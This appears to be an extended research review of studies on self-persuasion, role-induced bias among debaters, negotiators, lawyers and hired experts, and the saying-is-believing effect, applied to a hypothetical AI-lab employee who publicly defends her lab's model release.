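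The researchers measured attitudes straight after the essay, so the half-point effect could have disappeared within hours. It is also unclear how large the effect would be in an AI lab. It might be larger for Hanna because she prepared for a weekend rather than five minutes, or smaller because she knows far more about AI safety than most students know about university finance.

### The argument over choice

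Several psychologists think free choice still matters and that the replication failed to show it. Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the same data using how free the students said they had felt, rather than what the experimenter had told them about choice. Among those who wrote in favour of the policy, only students who reported a lot of freedom had changed their attitudes to match their essays. Pauer and his co-authors conclude that feeling free plays a crucial role, as the original theory held.

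Sleegers and colleagues replied that nobody had randomly assigned how free the students felt. A student who detests higher fees may feel less free while writing in favour of them and also be harder to persuade, without one causing the other. Or people who generally feel in control of their lives may also feel freer to change their opinions. In the neutral group, students who felt freer changed less, and Sleegers and colleagues don't see how dissonance theory would explain that.

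The reanalysis has another problem. Random assignment raised felt freedom by about two points out of nine. If feeling free makes people change their attitudes, this increase should have produced some extra attitude change, but it produced only 0.03 of a point. The students may have just repeated what the experimenter had told them, without feeling any freer. That would explain the result, but it would also make their ratings a poor measure of felt freedom, and the reanalysis depends on those ratings.

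Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones also objected in 2024 that the instructed students, who rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, may have felt free enough to experience dissonance themselves. Pauer and his co-authors suggested something similar, noting that people now routinely agree to things like browser cookies and that researchers tell participants they can withdraw. Sleegers and colleagues accept that experiments may have changed in this way. But they found that in nine earlier studies the supposedly unfree group had felt even freer, and the researchers had still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory. The instructed students' ratings were also spread slightly more widely than if every answer from 1 to 9 had been equally common, so many of them must have felt they had little choice.

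Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones suggested other things that might have gone wrong. Students might have blamed their unease on the pandemic and its masks instead of on the essay, or the short unrelated task at the start might have made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues answer that unease about the pandemic should also have wiped out the effect of writing the essay. People in everyday life have nearly always just been doing something unrelated. If that were enough to prevent dissonance, it would rarely occur outside a laboratory, and Hanna would have little reason to worry about it.

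Sleegers and colleagues tested only one way of producing dissonance, so they don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory. Buttlar and colleagues, who include Vaidis, recommend trying other ways. They mention research on people who care about animals but eat meat, which has had some success in a registered replication.

A preprint, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, is more sceptical and draws on evidence from outside the laboratory. It reports that conscripts don't come to justify their military service in the way induced compliance would predict, that harsher initiation doesn't make fraternities more united, and that cults tend not to survive failed prophecies. These findings are useful tests of how widely the theory applies, but the situations aren't much like the essay task. Conscripts have little choice about serving, so the standard version of the theory wouldn't predict much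 change in them. More importantly for Hanna, people can be conscripted or initiated without coming up with any arguments, so these cases provide little evidence about what happens to someone who does.

The results could also differ between cultures, for example if people who see themselves as more independent feel a greater need to justify their choices. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is a registered plan to look for such differences in the replication's 3,822 participants. Because the analysis would use the same data, it could suggest where choice matters, but a new experiment would have to confirm any pattern it found.

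## What happens to experienced debaters who are given a side at random?

The students in the tuition experiment wrote for five minutes, and little depended on how well they argued. People who regularly argue for assigned sides might have learned not to be persuaded by their own arguments. Schwardmann and colleagues surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international debating tournaments. Most were students, and on average they had more than two years of experience in competitive debating. The Munich and Rotterdam tournaments were held in person in 2019, and the Amsterdam and London ones were held online in 2020 and 2021.

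In each round, the organisers announce a motion, and a draw sends two teams of two to propose it and two to oppose it. The teams get 15 minutes to prepare and may not research the topic. They then debate for about an hour, and adjudicators rank them. The researchers added a five-minute survey just before the first speech and another just after the last. (They won the organisers over by paying a large share of the tournaments' costs.)

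One of the 19 motions was that the house regrets the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters on both sides estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages for the UK in the Schengen Area, Europe's passport-free zone. That result would have supported the proposers' case. Debaters also estimated the proposing teams' chances of winning in the other rooms, and divided money between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement. An even split gave each charity €5, but allocating everything to one charity gave it only €7, which discouraged extreme choices.

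No debater answered the same factual question before and after a debate, so they couldn't simply repeat an earlier answer to look consistent.

### A gap after 15 minutes

At the start of the tournament, before anyone knew the motions, future proposers and opposers gave practically identical answers to the factual questions. After 15 minutes of preparation, their answers were about 7 points apart.

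| Measure | Gap before the debate | Standardised effect (*d*) | Gap after the debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual belief (0 to 100) | 7.2 | 0.26 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the proposing side (0 to 100) | 5.9 | 0.23 | 7.9 (online only) |
| Giving (nine steps) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Arguing a side changed what these debaters believed much more clearly than it changed where they sent money. The gap in giving before the debate could easily be chance. The two tournaments held in person showed a clear gap of 0.28 steps, and the online ones showed none. The researchers suspect that online debaters rushed this question, which was the last and most complicated. After the debate, the gap across all four tournaments was statistically significant, but it was only 0.2 of a step, worth about 20 or 25 cents.

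The gap in factual beliefs between the two assigned sides was larger than the gap associated with politics. Debaters whose left-right leanings matched the motion were 4.6 points more inclined to believe facts that supported it. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, found a difference of only 2.4 points when they divided left from right at the median debater. Politics did influence the debaters' giving more than their assigned side did. It probably matters more among the general public, since most of the debaters leaned left.

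Laboratory studies usually find more self-persuasion. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated an average *d* of 0.87 across seven of them, about five times the 0.18 average across their own three measures. The ratio falls to about three and a half for factual belief and confidence alone, because the result for giving was near zero. The biggest laboratory effects came from experiments in which people bargained or gave financial advice. The two experiments in which people had to convince others that they had done well on a test found effects of 0.31 and 0.11, close to those for the debaters.

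Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that journals may have favoured large effects, and that laboratory researchers may have picked cases that left plenty of room for self-persuasion. The choice of topic mattered at the tournaments. The effect on factual belief was 0.45 for the motion on freedom of movement and 0.83 for one on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, but −0.28 for one on seizing empty homes during a housing shortage. These estimates are rough, because only about 120 debaters answered on each motion. Still, the researchers attribute about 62% of the variation in factual belief between rounds to real differences rather than sampling error. A researcher who studied a single motion could have found an effect three times the average, as with the private military motion, or concluded from the housing motion that self-persuasion didn't exist.

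### Opposing arguments, money, experience and awareness

The debaters learned from an hour of listening to the other side, but it did not detectably undo the effect. In the online tournaments, the average number of arguments they could list for the opposing side rose from 2.8 to 3.5. The gap in factual belief shrank slightly and the gaps in confidence and giving grew slightly, but all of these changes could be due to chance. The study had a 79% chance of detecting a halving of the factual gap, so it could have missed a smaller reduction.

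The political gap in factual belief did shrink during the debate, from 4.6 points to 1.4. Schwardmann and colleagues think this gap behaved differently because debaters spent the hour defending their assigned side, while many were arguing against their own politics. If so, hearing the other side helps less while a person is still answering it, which would weaken the idea that a tough interviewer could keep Hanna's judgement unbiased.

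In the online tournaments, the researchers also randomly assigned each question about facts or confidence a prize of €5 or €50 for accuracy. The larger prize made practically no difference to the factual gap. The confidence gap was 9.0 points with the small prize and about 5.0 with the large one, but the estimate of this difference is too imprecise to rule out chance.

This is some evidence that the debaters believed their answers, since people who were only keeping up appearances should have become more honest when honesty paid more. But the debaters' errors cost them only about €2 on a €50 question, compared with what the adjudicators could expect to win. The expected cost of slanting any particular answer was a good deal less than that, because the researchers paid out on only one randomly chosen €50 question. The experiment didn't test what people would do if a mistake could cost them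 a month's salary.

Experience seemed to reduce the factual gap, which was 10.0 points among debaters with no more than the median number of years in debating and 4.1 among the more experienced. Debaters who had done well at past tournaments also had about half the factual gap of the others. Neither experience nor success reduced the gap in confidence. Experienced debaters were just as likely as novices to overrate the chances of strangers arguing their side in another room.

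Debaters were not randomly assigned their level of experience, so something other than debating may have protected the experienced debaters' factual beliefs. They may have known more about the topics to begin with, or people who are easily persuaded by their own speeches may quit debating sooner.

People in debating seem to know about the effect. At the online tournaments, the researchers paid adjudicators, who were experienced debaters, to predict how each side would answer. The adjudicators predicted a factual gap of 10.5 points (the actual gap was 7.8) and a confidence gap of 7.7 (the actual gap was 7.2). They also had some success in predicting which motions would produce larger gaps.

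Schwardmann and colleagues think this suggests that self-persuasion happens despite awareness of it. That may be right, but the adjudicators were predicting other people's answers, and asking them about each side separately may also have given them the idea that the sides would differ. The debaters' own awareness is harder to judge. At the end of the tournaments, 19% of those who answered a question about the research's purpose guessed it correctly, and excluding these debaters reduced the factual gap only from 7.2 points to 6.9. A better test would warn a random half of the debaters about self-persuasion before they prepared.

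### How long it lasted, and how much the arguments explain

On the second day of the online tournaments, the researchers repeated the factual questions that debaters had answered before learning the motions. The two sides were still 4.1 points apart, about 80% of the gap measured straight after the debates. All but one of these debates had taken place the day before, and excluding that one made almost no difference. Any wish to be consistent with their original answers should have narrowed the gap. The researchers couldn't contact the debaters after the tournaments, so nobody knows whether the gap lasted a week.

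Schwardmann and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect arose because debaters thought of more arguments for their own side than for the other: 14% for factual belief, 44% for confidence and 58% for giving. The last figure means little because there was no clear effect on giving. The difference between the other two would make sense if confidence in a side depends largely on how many arguments one can think of for it, while a guess about a survey result doesn't.

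All three figures depend on the assumption that nothing else affected both the arguments and the answers. A debater who already leaned towards her assigned side might find more arguments for it and also be more confident in it, which would make the arguments look more important than they were. On the other hand, the analysis used only the number of arguments on each side, so it would miss the bias of a debater who found three for each side but examined her opponents' three much more critically.

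### Has anyone repeated the study?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study at new tournaments, but Brunetti and colleagues, working with the Institute for Replication, reanalysed the original data. They found that the main results held up under different statistical methods. For example, the factual gap was 6.2 points instead of 7.2 when they adjusted for the debaters' answers at the start of the tournament. They also found a smaller confidence gap among women (about 3 points) than among men (7.5), but no such difference in the factual gap. This comparison was exploratory, so it needs confirmation.

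Their most interesting result is that proposers had moved 9.3 points towards the motion since the start of the tournament, while opposers hadn't clearly moved. Schwardmann and colleagues had concluded that both sides persuaded themselves equally, because the adjudicators' average of 54.6 lay between the opposers' 51.5 and the proposers' 60.5. But even by that measure the two sides weren't quite equal, since proposers were 5.9 points from the adjudicators' average and opposers were 3.1.

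A general drift towards the motion, like the neutral group's in the tuition experiment, would explain these findings. If the adjudicators are a fair guide, this drift accounts for four or five of the proposers' nine points, and it would have hidden the opposers' movement in the other direction. This matters for Hanna, who is in the proposers' position, because splitting the factual gap evenly gives her a shift of 3.6 points, while the comparison with the adjudicators suggests it could be nearer 6.

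Little and Nunnari provide the closest test with new participants. They randomly assigned people to argue for or against real American ballot propositions and gave everyone four pieces of information about the proposition. When people learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. When they learned their side first, the difference was nearly 12%. In a parallel experiment, people didn't have to argue but learned which party's politicians supported a proposition, and it made no difference whether they learned this before or after reading the information. So having to argue seems to have changed how people took in the information, while knowing their party's position did not.

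In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, Zhang and Rand (2024) planned to compare people paid to persuade others with people paid only to summarise one side's arguments. If people persuade themselves mainly in order to convince others, summarising should have less effect. Rand lists the published version as *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025). According to Little and Nunnari, it reports that giving people a reason to attend to information shifted their beliefs about as much as giving them a side to argue. This supports one-sided search as the explanation, so a junior employee who only drafts the talking points may also be affected.

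### From a weekend tournament to a job

Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that self-persuasion might make salespeople too optimistic about their products and founders too confident about their companies. They acknowledge that this is speculative. Kish (2022), in *Polarized Speech*, quotes Schwardmann describing the work as a window into politics. Whether the findings also apply to Hanna's lab depends on how her situation differs from a debater's.

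Several differences should make the effect larger for Hanna. She had a weekend to prepare instead of 15 minutes, and she could look things up. She knew which side she was on before she read the test results, the order that produced the larger difference in Little and Nunnari's experiment. Debaters draw sides in every round, so they are regularly reminded that their side is arbitrary, and Hanna has no such reminder. They also switch sides and topics constantly, so what they argue on Saturday afternoon doesn't reinforce what they came to believe about freedom of movement that morning. Hanna may defend the same company for years. A debater can also decide afterwards that the other side was right without any consequences, whereas Hanna would have to conclude that her employer had released a model too early, and perhaps that she had helped.

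Other differences should make the effect smaller. The debaters were guessing at statistics that many of them had probably never thought about. Hanna has thought about the release for months and knows the evidence, so a new argument should move her less. If the veteran debaters did better on facts because they knew more, her knowledge should help her too. She will also see some of what happens after the release, while a debater rarely finds out whether a motion would have worked. Colleagues who were already 95% sure the release was right have little room to become surer.

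It isn't clear whether switching sides protects debaters from self-persuasion. Years of it might teach them to hold their conclusions tentatively, or it might train them to convince themselves within 15 minutes of anything they are told to argue. It also isn't clear whether a judged debate is a good model for a friendly podcast conversation.

The biggest unknown is whether the effect accumulates with repetition. Half of the confidence gap is about 3 points, which would explain only a small part of Hanna's rise from 40% to 65%. Five podcasts could add 15 points if each added 3 and nothing faded, or only 3 points if the later ones went over the same arguments. Schwardmann and colleagues list the effect of arguing one side over a long period as an open question, which a two-day tournament is too short to answer.

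## Do negotiators, lawyers and hired experts come to believe their own side?

Negotiators, lawyers and expert witnesses keep their side for as long as a case lasts, whereas debaters give theirs up when the round ends. Misjudging the case can also cost these professionals or their clients money. Researchers use the term "role-induced bias" for a shift in judgement towards the side a person represents. The term covers more than self-persuasion, because people may read the evidence differently as soon as they know their side, before they have argued anything.

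### Two readers of the same file

In *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (1993), Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues gave pairs of students the file of a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly chose one student in each pair to play the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Both knew that they had the same file, and that a real judge had also read it and decided how much the driver should pay.

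Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award and said what a fair settlement would be. The plaintiffs guessed $38,953 on average and the defendants $24,426. The judge had awarded $30,560, so each side was wrong in its own favour. They disagreed even more about a fair settlement, which the plaintiffs put at $37,028 and the defendants at $19,318.

The pairs then had 30 minutes to settle. Every five minutes, both students made a sealed offer. If the offers overlapped, they settled at the midpoint, and if not, each paid $5,000 in legal fees. If they never agreed, the judge's award applied. (Each $10,000 in the case was worth one real dollar to the students.) The further apart a pair's guesses about the award were, the less likely they were to settle.

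That didn't prove that biased guesses prevent settlements, since a stubborn person might both expect a generous judge and refuse to compromise. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues therefore varied when people learned their role (*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, 1995). Some learned it before they read the file. Others read the file, guessed the award and judged what was fair, and learned their role only just before they negotiated. The economist David Autor explains the reasoning in his lecture notes (*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, 2006): it should be easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it.

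Pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle more often than pairs who learned them later. When the researchers controlled for the gap between the two people's judgements, the timing no longer seemed to matter, which suggests that learning roles early hindered settlement by widening that gap. Little and Nunnari later found something similar with ballot propositions, where people's votes depended more on their side if they learned it before the facts.

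Bluffing can't easily explain this result, because everyone knew their side by the time they negotiated and so had the same reason to bluff. The guesses about the award are weaker evidence of what people privately believed, because a guess within $5,000 of the actual award earned a bonus of only one dollar, while up to ten dollars depended on the negotiation.

In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment on computers and got largely similar results. The finding replicated much better than the effect of free choice did in the tuition experiment.

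### Expecting to win, or thinking one ought to

Each side's expectation that the judge would favour it does not seem to fully explain why the pairs failed to settle. In the 1995 version, people who never settled paid $25,000 each in fees. Suppose two people facing those fees have the average expectations from the 1993 experiment. If they don't settle, the plaintiff expects to end up with about $14,000 after fees, and the defendant expects to pay about $49,400 in total. Any immediate settlement between those figures would leave both better off than they expect to be without one. For no such settlement to exist, their guesses about the award would have to differ by more than $50,000.

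In a later experiment with the same case, *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) compared pairs of business students who settled with pairs who didn't. The guesses differed by $6,562 on average among those who settled and by $41,800 among those who failed. Even the $41,800 gap leaves some room for a deal. Some people may have held out hoping the other side would give in, and some may have turned down an offer they thought unfair, even though it was better than what they expected from the judge.

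The second explanation fits the 1993 result that role affected judgements of fairness more than predictions. The debaters showed the opposite pattern, as their side clearly changed their factual beliefs but hardly changed where they sent money. The negotiators had something to gain from a particular idea of fairness, and the debaters didn't. If that explains the difference, Hanna is more like a negotiator, because she has a stake in thinking that her lab behaved reasonably. But the researchers paid no bonus for an honest answer about fairness, so some negotiators may have said what suited them.

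Babcock and her co-authors also provide part of the test that was missing from the debating study. In earlier work, they had told some negotiators about the bias in advance. It made no difference to the size of the bias or to the number of settlements. The negotiators expected the other person to be biased but seemed to think that they were immune themselves. (Making people write down the weaknesses in their own case worked much better.)

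All of these negotiators were students. In a 1996 survey of professionals, Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein asked representatives of teachers' unions and school districts which other districts they considered comparable to their own. Each side can use pay in comparable districts to justify its demands. The researchers found a link between self-serving answers and failed negotiations. But Autor points out that the answers may have been strategic, and nobody randomly assigned people to a union or a school board.

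### Lawyers who argue and then predict

Lawyers need to judge their own cases accurately, because clients rely on their estimates when deciding whether to sue or settle. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, studied practising lawyers' predictions about their current cases and found that the predictions leaned towards the lawyers' own side. But lawyers have some choice over which side they work for, so a lawyer may have thought a case was strong before taking it, just as Hanna's colleagues may have joined the lab because they already agreed with it.

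Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, avoided this problem by using students who couldn't choose their role. At two leading American law schools, 391 students argued a mock Supreme Court case about whether two fund managers were guilty of insider trading. They worked in threes, with one student representing the government, one representing a defendant and one acting as judge. In most semesters, students learned their role in class, read about two pages on the case, and argued it for ten minutes. They were then asked in an anonymous survey who would win.

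Half of those who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had represented the defendant and 40% of the judges. Spamann notes that this gap of 30 percentage points between the two sides doesn't mean that everyone was biased, because it would be just as large if 30% of the students always predicted a win for their own side and the other 70% ignored their role.

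The students had little to gain from pretending, since nobody could reward them for claiming that their side would win. But nobody paid them to be accurate either, so some may have repeated the case they had just made. In two semesters, a random half of the students saw a reminder in the survey that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers. The gap was 26 points with the reminder and 31 points among students who learned their role in class and saw no reminder. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out that the reminder narrowed the gap somewhat.

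Spamann's results also give a little evidence about whether the bias grows with time. In the first semester, students had the case and their role for five days instead of less than an hour, and the gap was 29 points. In 2012, Eigen and Listokin found a similar bias among law students at the end of moot court competitions, after a median of more than 30 hours of work on the case. According to *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on how people decide whether to settle lawsuits, those students also saw greater moral value in the arguments for their assigned side.

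Thirty hours of work on a case apparently didn't produce far more bias than 40 minutes did, as it should have if the bias kept growing as people worked. That is mildly reassuring for someone who prepares for many podcasts. But the two studies used different cases and questions, and Spamann's five-day figure has a margin of error of 26 points either way. A student who works on one case for a month is also in a different position from a researcher who defends one company for years.

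### Paying people to be right once the role is over

In *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, Engel and Glöckner (2012) did more to remove reasons to pretend. They gave 149 students in Bonn a file about Hans, a construction manager accused of stealing €5,200 from his employer's safe. A technician was 95% sure he had seen Hans rush out of the accounts office at about 7.15 p.m. But a manager had seen Hans at 8 p.m. at a school across town, a journey of 45 to 50 minutes. Each student played an intern for either the prosecution or the defence and spent 20 minutes outlining a speech for that side.

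The students then predicted what real judges had decided after reading the same evidence. A correct prediction earned €5, and the speech earned nothing. Of those who had worked for the prosecution, 64% predicted a conviction, compared with 50% of those who had worked for the defence. On average, the prosecution's interns thought there was a 66% chance that Hans had stolen the money, and the defence's interns put it at 50%. (Three of the four judges would have convicted him.)

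In a second experiment with 92 students, the prize was €100, but only one student in ten could receive it, so a correct answer was worth only €10 on average. The figures were 56% and 40%, a gap about as large as before. Neither experiment is strong evidence by itself. The first result is statistically significant only in a test that assumes the bias could go in only one direction, and the second narrowly misses significance even in that test. Still, the two results are similar, and in both experiments students could earn money by answering honestly after their role had ended, so most of the gap is probably a difference in what they believed.

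A third experiment, with only 29 students, is less convincing on this point. The students could now avoid a verdict by agreeing on a fine. On a scale from 0 to 100 days' income, the prosecution's interns named the lowest fine they would accept and the defence's interns named the highest. If the two figures were compatible, Hans would pay the midpoint. The prosecution's minimum averaged 70 days' income, and the defence's maximum averaged 18.

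Engel and Glöckner describe this as an even stronger bias, because exaggerated demands make agreement less likely and so harm the side that makes them. But under a midpoint rule, a prosecutor who asks for ten more days gets five more if the two sides still agree. Some exaggeration could therefore be sensible bargaining, so the 52-day gap can't all be due to changed belief.

### Discounting the other side's evidence

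The students in Bonn could reopen any piece of evidence while they wrote, and the computer recorded what they opened. The two groups opened almost the same evidence, and the differences didn't explain the gap in their predictions. This is evidence against the simplest version of the one-sided search explanation, that people come to believe their side because they look mostly at evidence that supports it.

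The interns' roles did affect how much weight they gave to the evidence. Before the experiment, they rated similar facts in unrelated stories on a scale from −500 to 500. For example, they judged how far to trust a witness who was 95% certain of having seen someone bring flowers to a colleague. At the end, they rated the evidence about Hans. Compared with their earlier ratings, the prosecution's interns gave the facts in his favour 125 points less weight on average, and the defence's interns gave the facts against him 55 points less. Neither group changed its view of its own side's evidence much.

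This may also help explain the effect on the debaters' factual beliefs, because the number of arguments they could think of accounted for little of it. If the same is true of Hanna, she could read every report of a fault in the model and still judge the release too favourably, because each report would worry her a little less than it would have before she took on the podcast.

The students predicted the verdict before they rated the evidence again, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their predictions.

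Engel and Glöckner also noticed that students who took longer over their prediction showed no clear bias. This doesn't establish that thinking longer would help Hanna, because nobody had assigned those students to think longer, and less biased people may find the question more difficult. The second experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would help. With €100 at stake, students took around 40 seconds instead of 20 to 30, and the gap between the two roles didn't shrink.

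Melnikoff and Strohminger argued in 2020 that advocacy affects beliefs automatically, meaning that advocates can't simply decide to keep their judgement separate from their job. Money and reminders failed to remove the bias, which is consistent with that view but doesn't show that no effort could succeed.

Telling people to be objective from the beginning may not be enough either. Engel and Glöckner describe an unpublished experiment in which Simon, Stenstrom and Read asked people to investigate a suspected case of cheating at a university. Some investigated for the university and others for the student, and all were told to be fair. The two groups' verdicts still differed by 17 percentage points. They also wanted their own side to win, although nobody had asked them to.

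### Experts who never have to argue

Forensic psychologists sometimes use a standard instrument to score how likely an offender is to commit another crime. The score should not depend on which side hired the psychologist. In real trials, it is hard to tell whether being hired by one side changes a psychologist's scores, because lawyers can look for an expert who already tends to give high or low ones.

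In 2013, Murrie and colleagues gave forensic experts the same files and led them to believe that either the prosecution or the defence had hired them. *More Than a Feelin'* reports that experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. Psychologists call this adversarial allegiance. Lawyers picking sympathetic experts can't explain the difference, because the researchers decided which side each expert believed had hired them.

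This experiment is valuable because the participants were professionals doing a task from their own job, but it is less informative about what they privately thought. An expert who wants to be useful to the client paying her has a reason to report a convenient score. She might think an offender deserves a middling score but report a higher one, or she might sincerely believe the higher one, and the reported score would be the same. Engel and Glöckner's students had no client left to please when they made their predictions, so their results are better evidence of a real change in belief, even though they had no legal training.

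The experts also didn't argue for anything, so their bias isn't strictly self-persuasion. They are therefore more comparable to some lab employees than to Hanna on her podcast. An AI researcher who assesses how dangerous a model is before its release may never defend the result in public, but she knows who employs her and probably knows which result they would welcome. This may affect her assessment as it affected the experts' scores, but that is an inference, since assessing a model's risks is a different task and her employer may also want to hear about problems early.

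### A side with no opponent and no verdict

These roles differ from a lab researcher's in several ways that could make the bias larger or smaller.

| Role | Who chose the side? | Does an opponent answer? | Does anyone rule on it? | How long does the role last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tournament debater | A public draw | Yes | Adjudicators rank the teams | One round |
| Student negotiator | The researchers | Yes, with rival offers | A judge, if the pair can't settle | One session |
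| Practising lawyer | The client and the lawyer | Yes | A court, unless the case settles | Until the case ends |
| Hired expert | Whoever hires the expert | Often, through the other side's lawyers or experts | A court, unless the case settles | Until the case ends |
| Lab researcher on a podcast | She chose the lab, and the lab chose its position | Only if the host or another guest does | Usually nobody | Possibly as long as she works there |

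Hanna chose her employer, so any study of people like her would have the same difficulty as the survey of practising lawyers. The experiments that assigned roles at random show that a role can bias people who didn't choose it, but they don't measure how much bias a role adds in people who chose their own.

The lack of an opponent probably matters less than one might expect. Spamann's students, like the debaters, had just heard the other side when they answered, yet the gap was still 30 points.

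It may matter more that nobody will rule on whether the release was right. A lawyer who keeps losing cases she expected to win could learn that she is too optimistic. Babcock and colleagues doubt that this happens often, because people would need many such surprises and could always blame the judge. Only around 5% of disputes that enter the American court system reach trial, so many lawyers can't often compare their predictions with a verdict. Hanna gets even less feedback, because if the model causes no obvious harm, she still won't know whether the lab was careful or lucky.

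The bias might also fade after a role ends. Engel and Glöckner cite research in which the reweighting of evidence disappeared after some time, and they suggest a cooling-off period for people involved in trials. The students in their own experiments made their predictions immediately after their speeches, so the experiments don't show whether the bias would have lasted until the next day. If it fades only once people stop representing a side, it may never fade in a researcher who speaks for her lab every few weeks.

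## Does adapting a message to an audience change what the speaker believes?

Unlike a debater, negotiator or lawyer, someone describing a decision may not be taking a side, but she will probably describe it more warmly to a listener who approves of it than to one who doesn't. Psychologists call this audience tuning, which means adapting a message to what the speaker thinks the audience believes. In 1978, Higgins and Rholes found that speakers later remembered a subject in a way that matched their adapted message, which is called the saying-is-believing effect.

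Participants in the standard experiment read a short essay about a man they have never met, whose behaviour could look good or bad. For example, he almost always finishes what he decides to do, and he rarely changes his mind even when he probably should. This could make him seem persistent or stubborn. Other passages could make him seem thrifty or stingy, or adventurous or reckless.

Participants know that they will describe the man, without naming him, to another student who has to pick him out from a group. The experimenter mentions in passing that this listener, who usually doesn't exist, knows the man and either likes or dislikes him. Participants write their description, spend some time on an unrelated task, and then try to recall the original essay as exactly as they can.

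Higgins and Rholes had participants read an essay about a man and then describe him in writing to a listener who liked or disliked him. Participants whose listener liked him tended to call him persistent, and they later remembered the essay as more favourable than participants whose listener disliked him did. This bias appeared even when participants recalled the essay two weeks later. It did not appear among those who expected to write a description but never did, so knowing the listener's opinion was not enough to bias their memory.

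Suppose Hanna's lab cut a safety test from six weeks to three because the early results were clean. She could call that efficient or hasty. If she calls it efficient when talking to someone who approves of the release, she may later remember the test report as more reassuring than it was.

### When the listener fails to understand

The bias could come from the speaker's own words, since she has rehearsed one version of the facts. Higgins later proposed that it also depends on the listener. In this theory, people adapt a message partly to create a shared reality, the sense that another person sees a subject as they do, and that sense makes the shared view feel true. If something undermines it, the bias should disappear, even when the speaker has said exactly the same thing.

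Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005), in *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, tested this with students in Cologne, who described a man called Michael to a listener called Armin. In the first experiment, 65 students wrote their descriptions and, ten minutes later, were told that Armin had or hadn't identified Michael. In the second, 66 students wrote to Armin, who was either a fellow student or a trainee hairdresser, a group the students felt less similar to. The third, with 127 students, varied both the feedback and Armin's group. Raters who didn't know what Armin supposedly thought of Michael scored each student's recall from −5 (extremely negative) to 5 (extremely positive).

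| Experiment and situation | Recall if Armin liked Michael | Recall if Armin disliked Michael | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Armin identified Michael | 0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| 1: Armin failed | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2: fellow student | 0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
| 2: hairdresser | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 3: fellow student who identified Michael | 1.22 | −0.72 | 1.94 |
| 3: fellow student who failed | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
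| 3: hairdresser who identified Michael | 0.28 | −0.57 | 0.85 |
| 3: hairdresser who failed | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |

When Armin failed, the bias almost disappeared. Students heard about the failure only after they had written their descriptions, so nothing they did while writing can explain the difference. In the second and third experiments, students also rated how much they trusted Armin's judgement of other people, and those who trusted him more showed more bias.

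The evidence about outsiders is weaker. With about 16 students in each group, a gap of 0.46 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but an experiment that small could easily miss a modest bias. In the third experiment, a hairdresser who succeeded seems to have produced some bias, and whether Armin was a student or a hairdresser made no clear difference overall. However, *Adjusting shared reality*, by Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, found no bias when the experimenter reported that the outsider had succeeded.

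The effect of failure also has a less psychological explanation. If Armin can't recognise Michael from a favourable description, perhaps the description was wrong, and it makes sense to rely on it less.

### Adapting a message for money or for fun

In 2008, Echterhoff and colleagues varied why people adapted their messages. Some participants received the usual instructions, some could earn money by suiting their description to the listener, and some were to exaggerate for fun. Higgins (2021), in *Shared Reality*, gives the averages on the same scale from −5 to 5. Descriptions for a listener who liked the man were more favourable than descriptions for one who disliked him, by 2.1 points with the usual instructions, 4.2 points when participants could earn money, and 8.4 points when they exaggerated for fun.

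Yet only people given the usual instructions showed biased recall. Their recall differed by 0.93 points depending on the listener's opinion, compared with about 0.01 or 0.02 points among the paid participants and those having fun. If repeating a slanted version were enough to distort memory, these two groups should have had the most distorted memories. Higgins's explanation is that they didn't experience their descriptions as the truth about the man.

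An earlier experiment by Todorov is less reassuring. According to Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, he told some participants to describe a person in a way that suited the listener. This removed the effect on their impressions of the person, but their memories were still biased. So Hanna might know that she is presenting the facts favorably, allow for that when she gives her opinion, and still misremember them. In *Shared-Reality Effects on Memory* (2010), Kopietz, Hellmann and colleagues gave a similar instruction to some of their 156 students and found the memory bias only among those who had adapted their messages without being told to.

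### Why dissonance doesn't explain it

The result for paid participants doesn't by itself count against cognitive dissonance theory, which also predicts that people change their beliefs less when they are paid. Telling participants to exaggerate for fun should have the same effect, because it also gives them a reason for what they wrote.

The results for failure are harder to reconcile with dissonance. A student who chose to slant her description and then learned that it hadn't worked has more reason for discomfort than one whose description succeeded. To relieve it, she should have moved further towards what she wrote, but she moved less. Higgins similarly argues that adapting a message for outsiders should cause more dissonance, and therefore more change, yet several studies found no bias in memory.

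The argument from failure depends on the assumption that bad consequences add to dissonance, which later research has questioned. Without that assumption, though, dissonance theory would predict the same bias after success and failure, which also didn't happen. The students may not have had much dissonance to relieve anyway, because they had no previous opinion of Michael and calling him persistent didn't contradict anything they had read.

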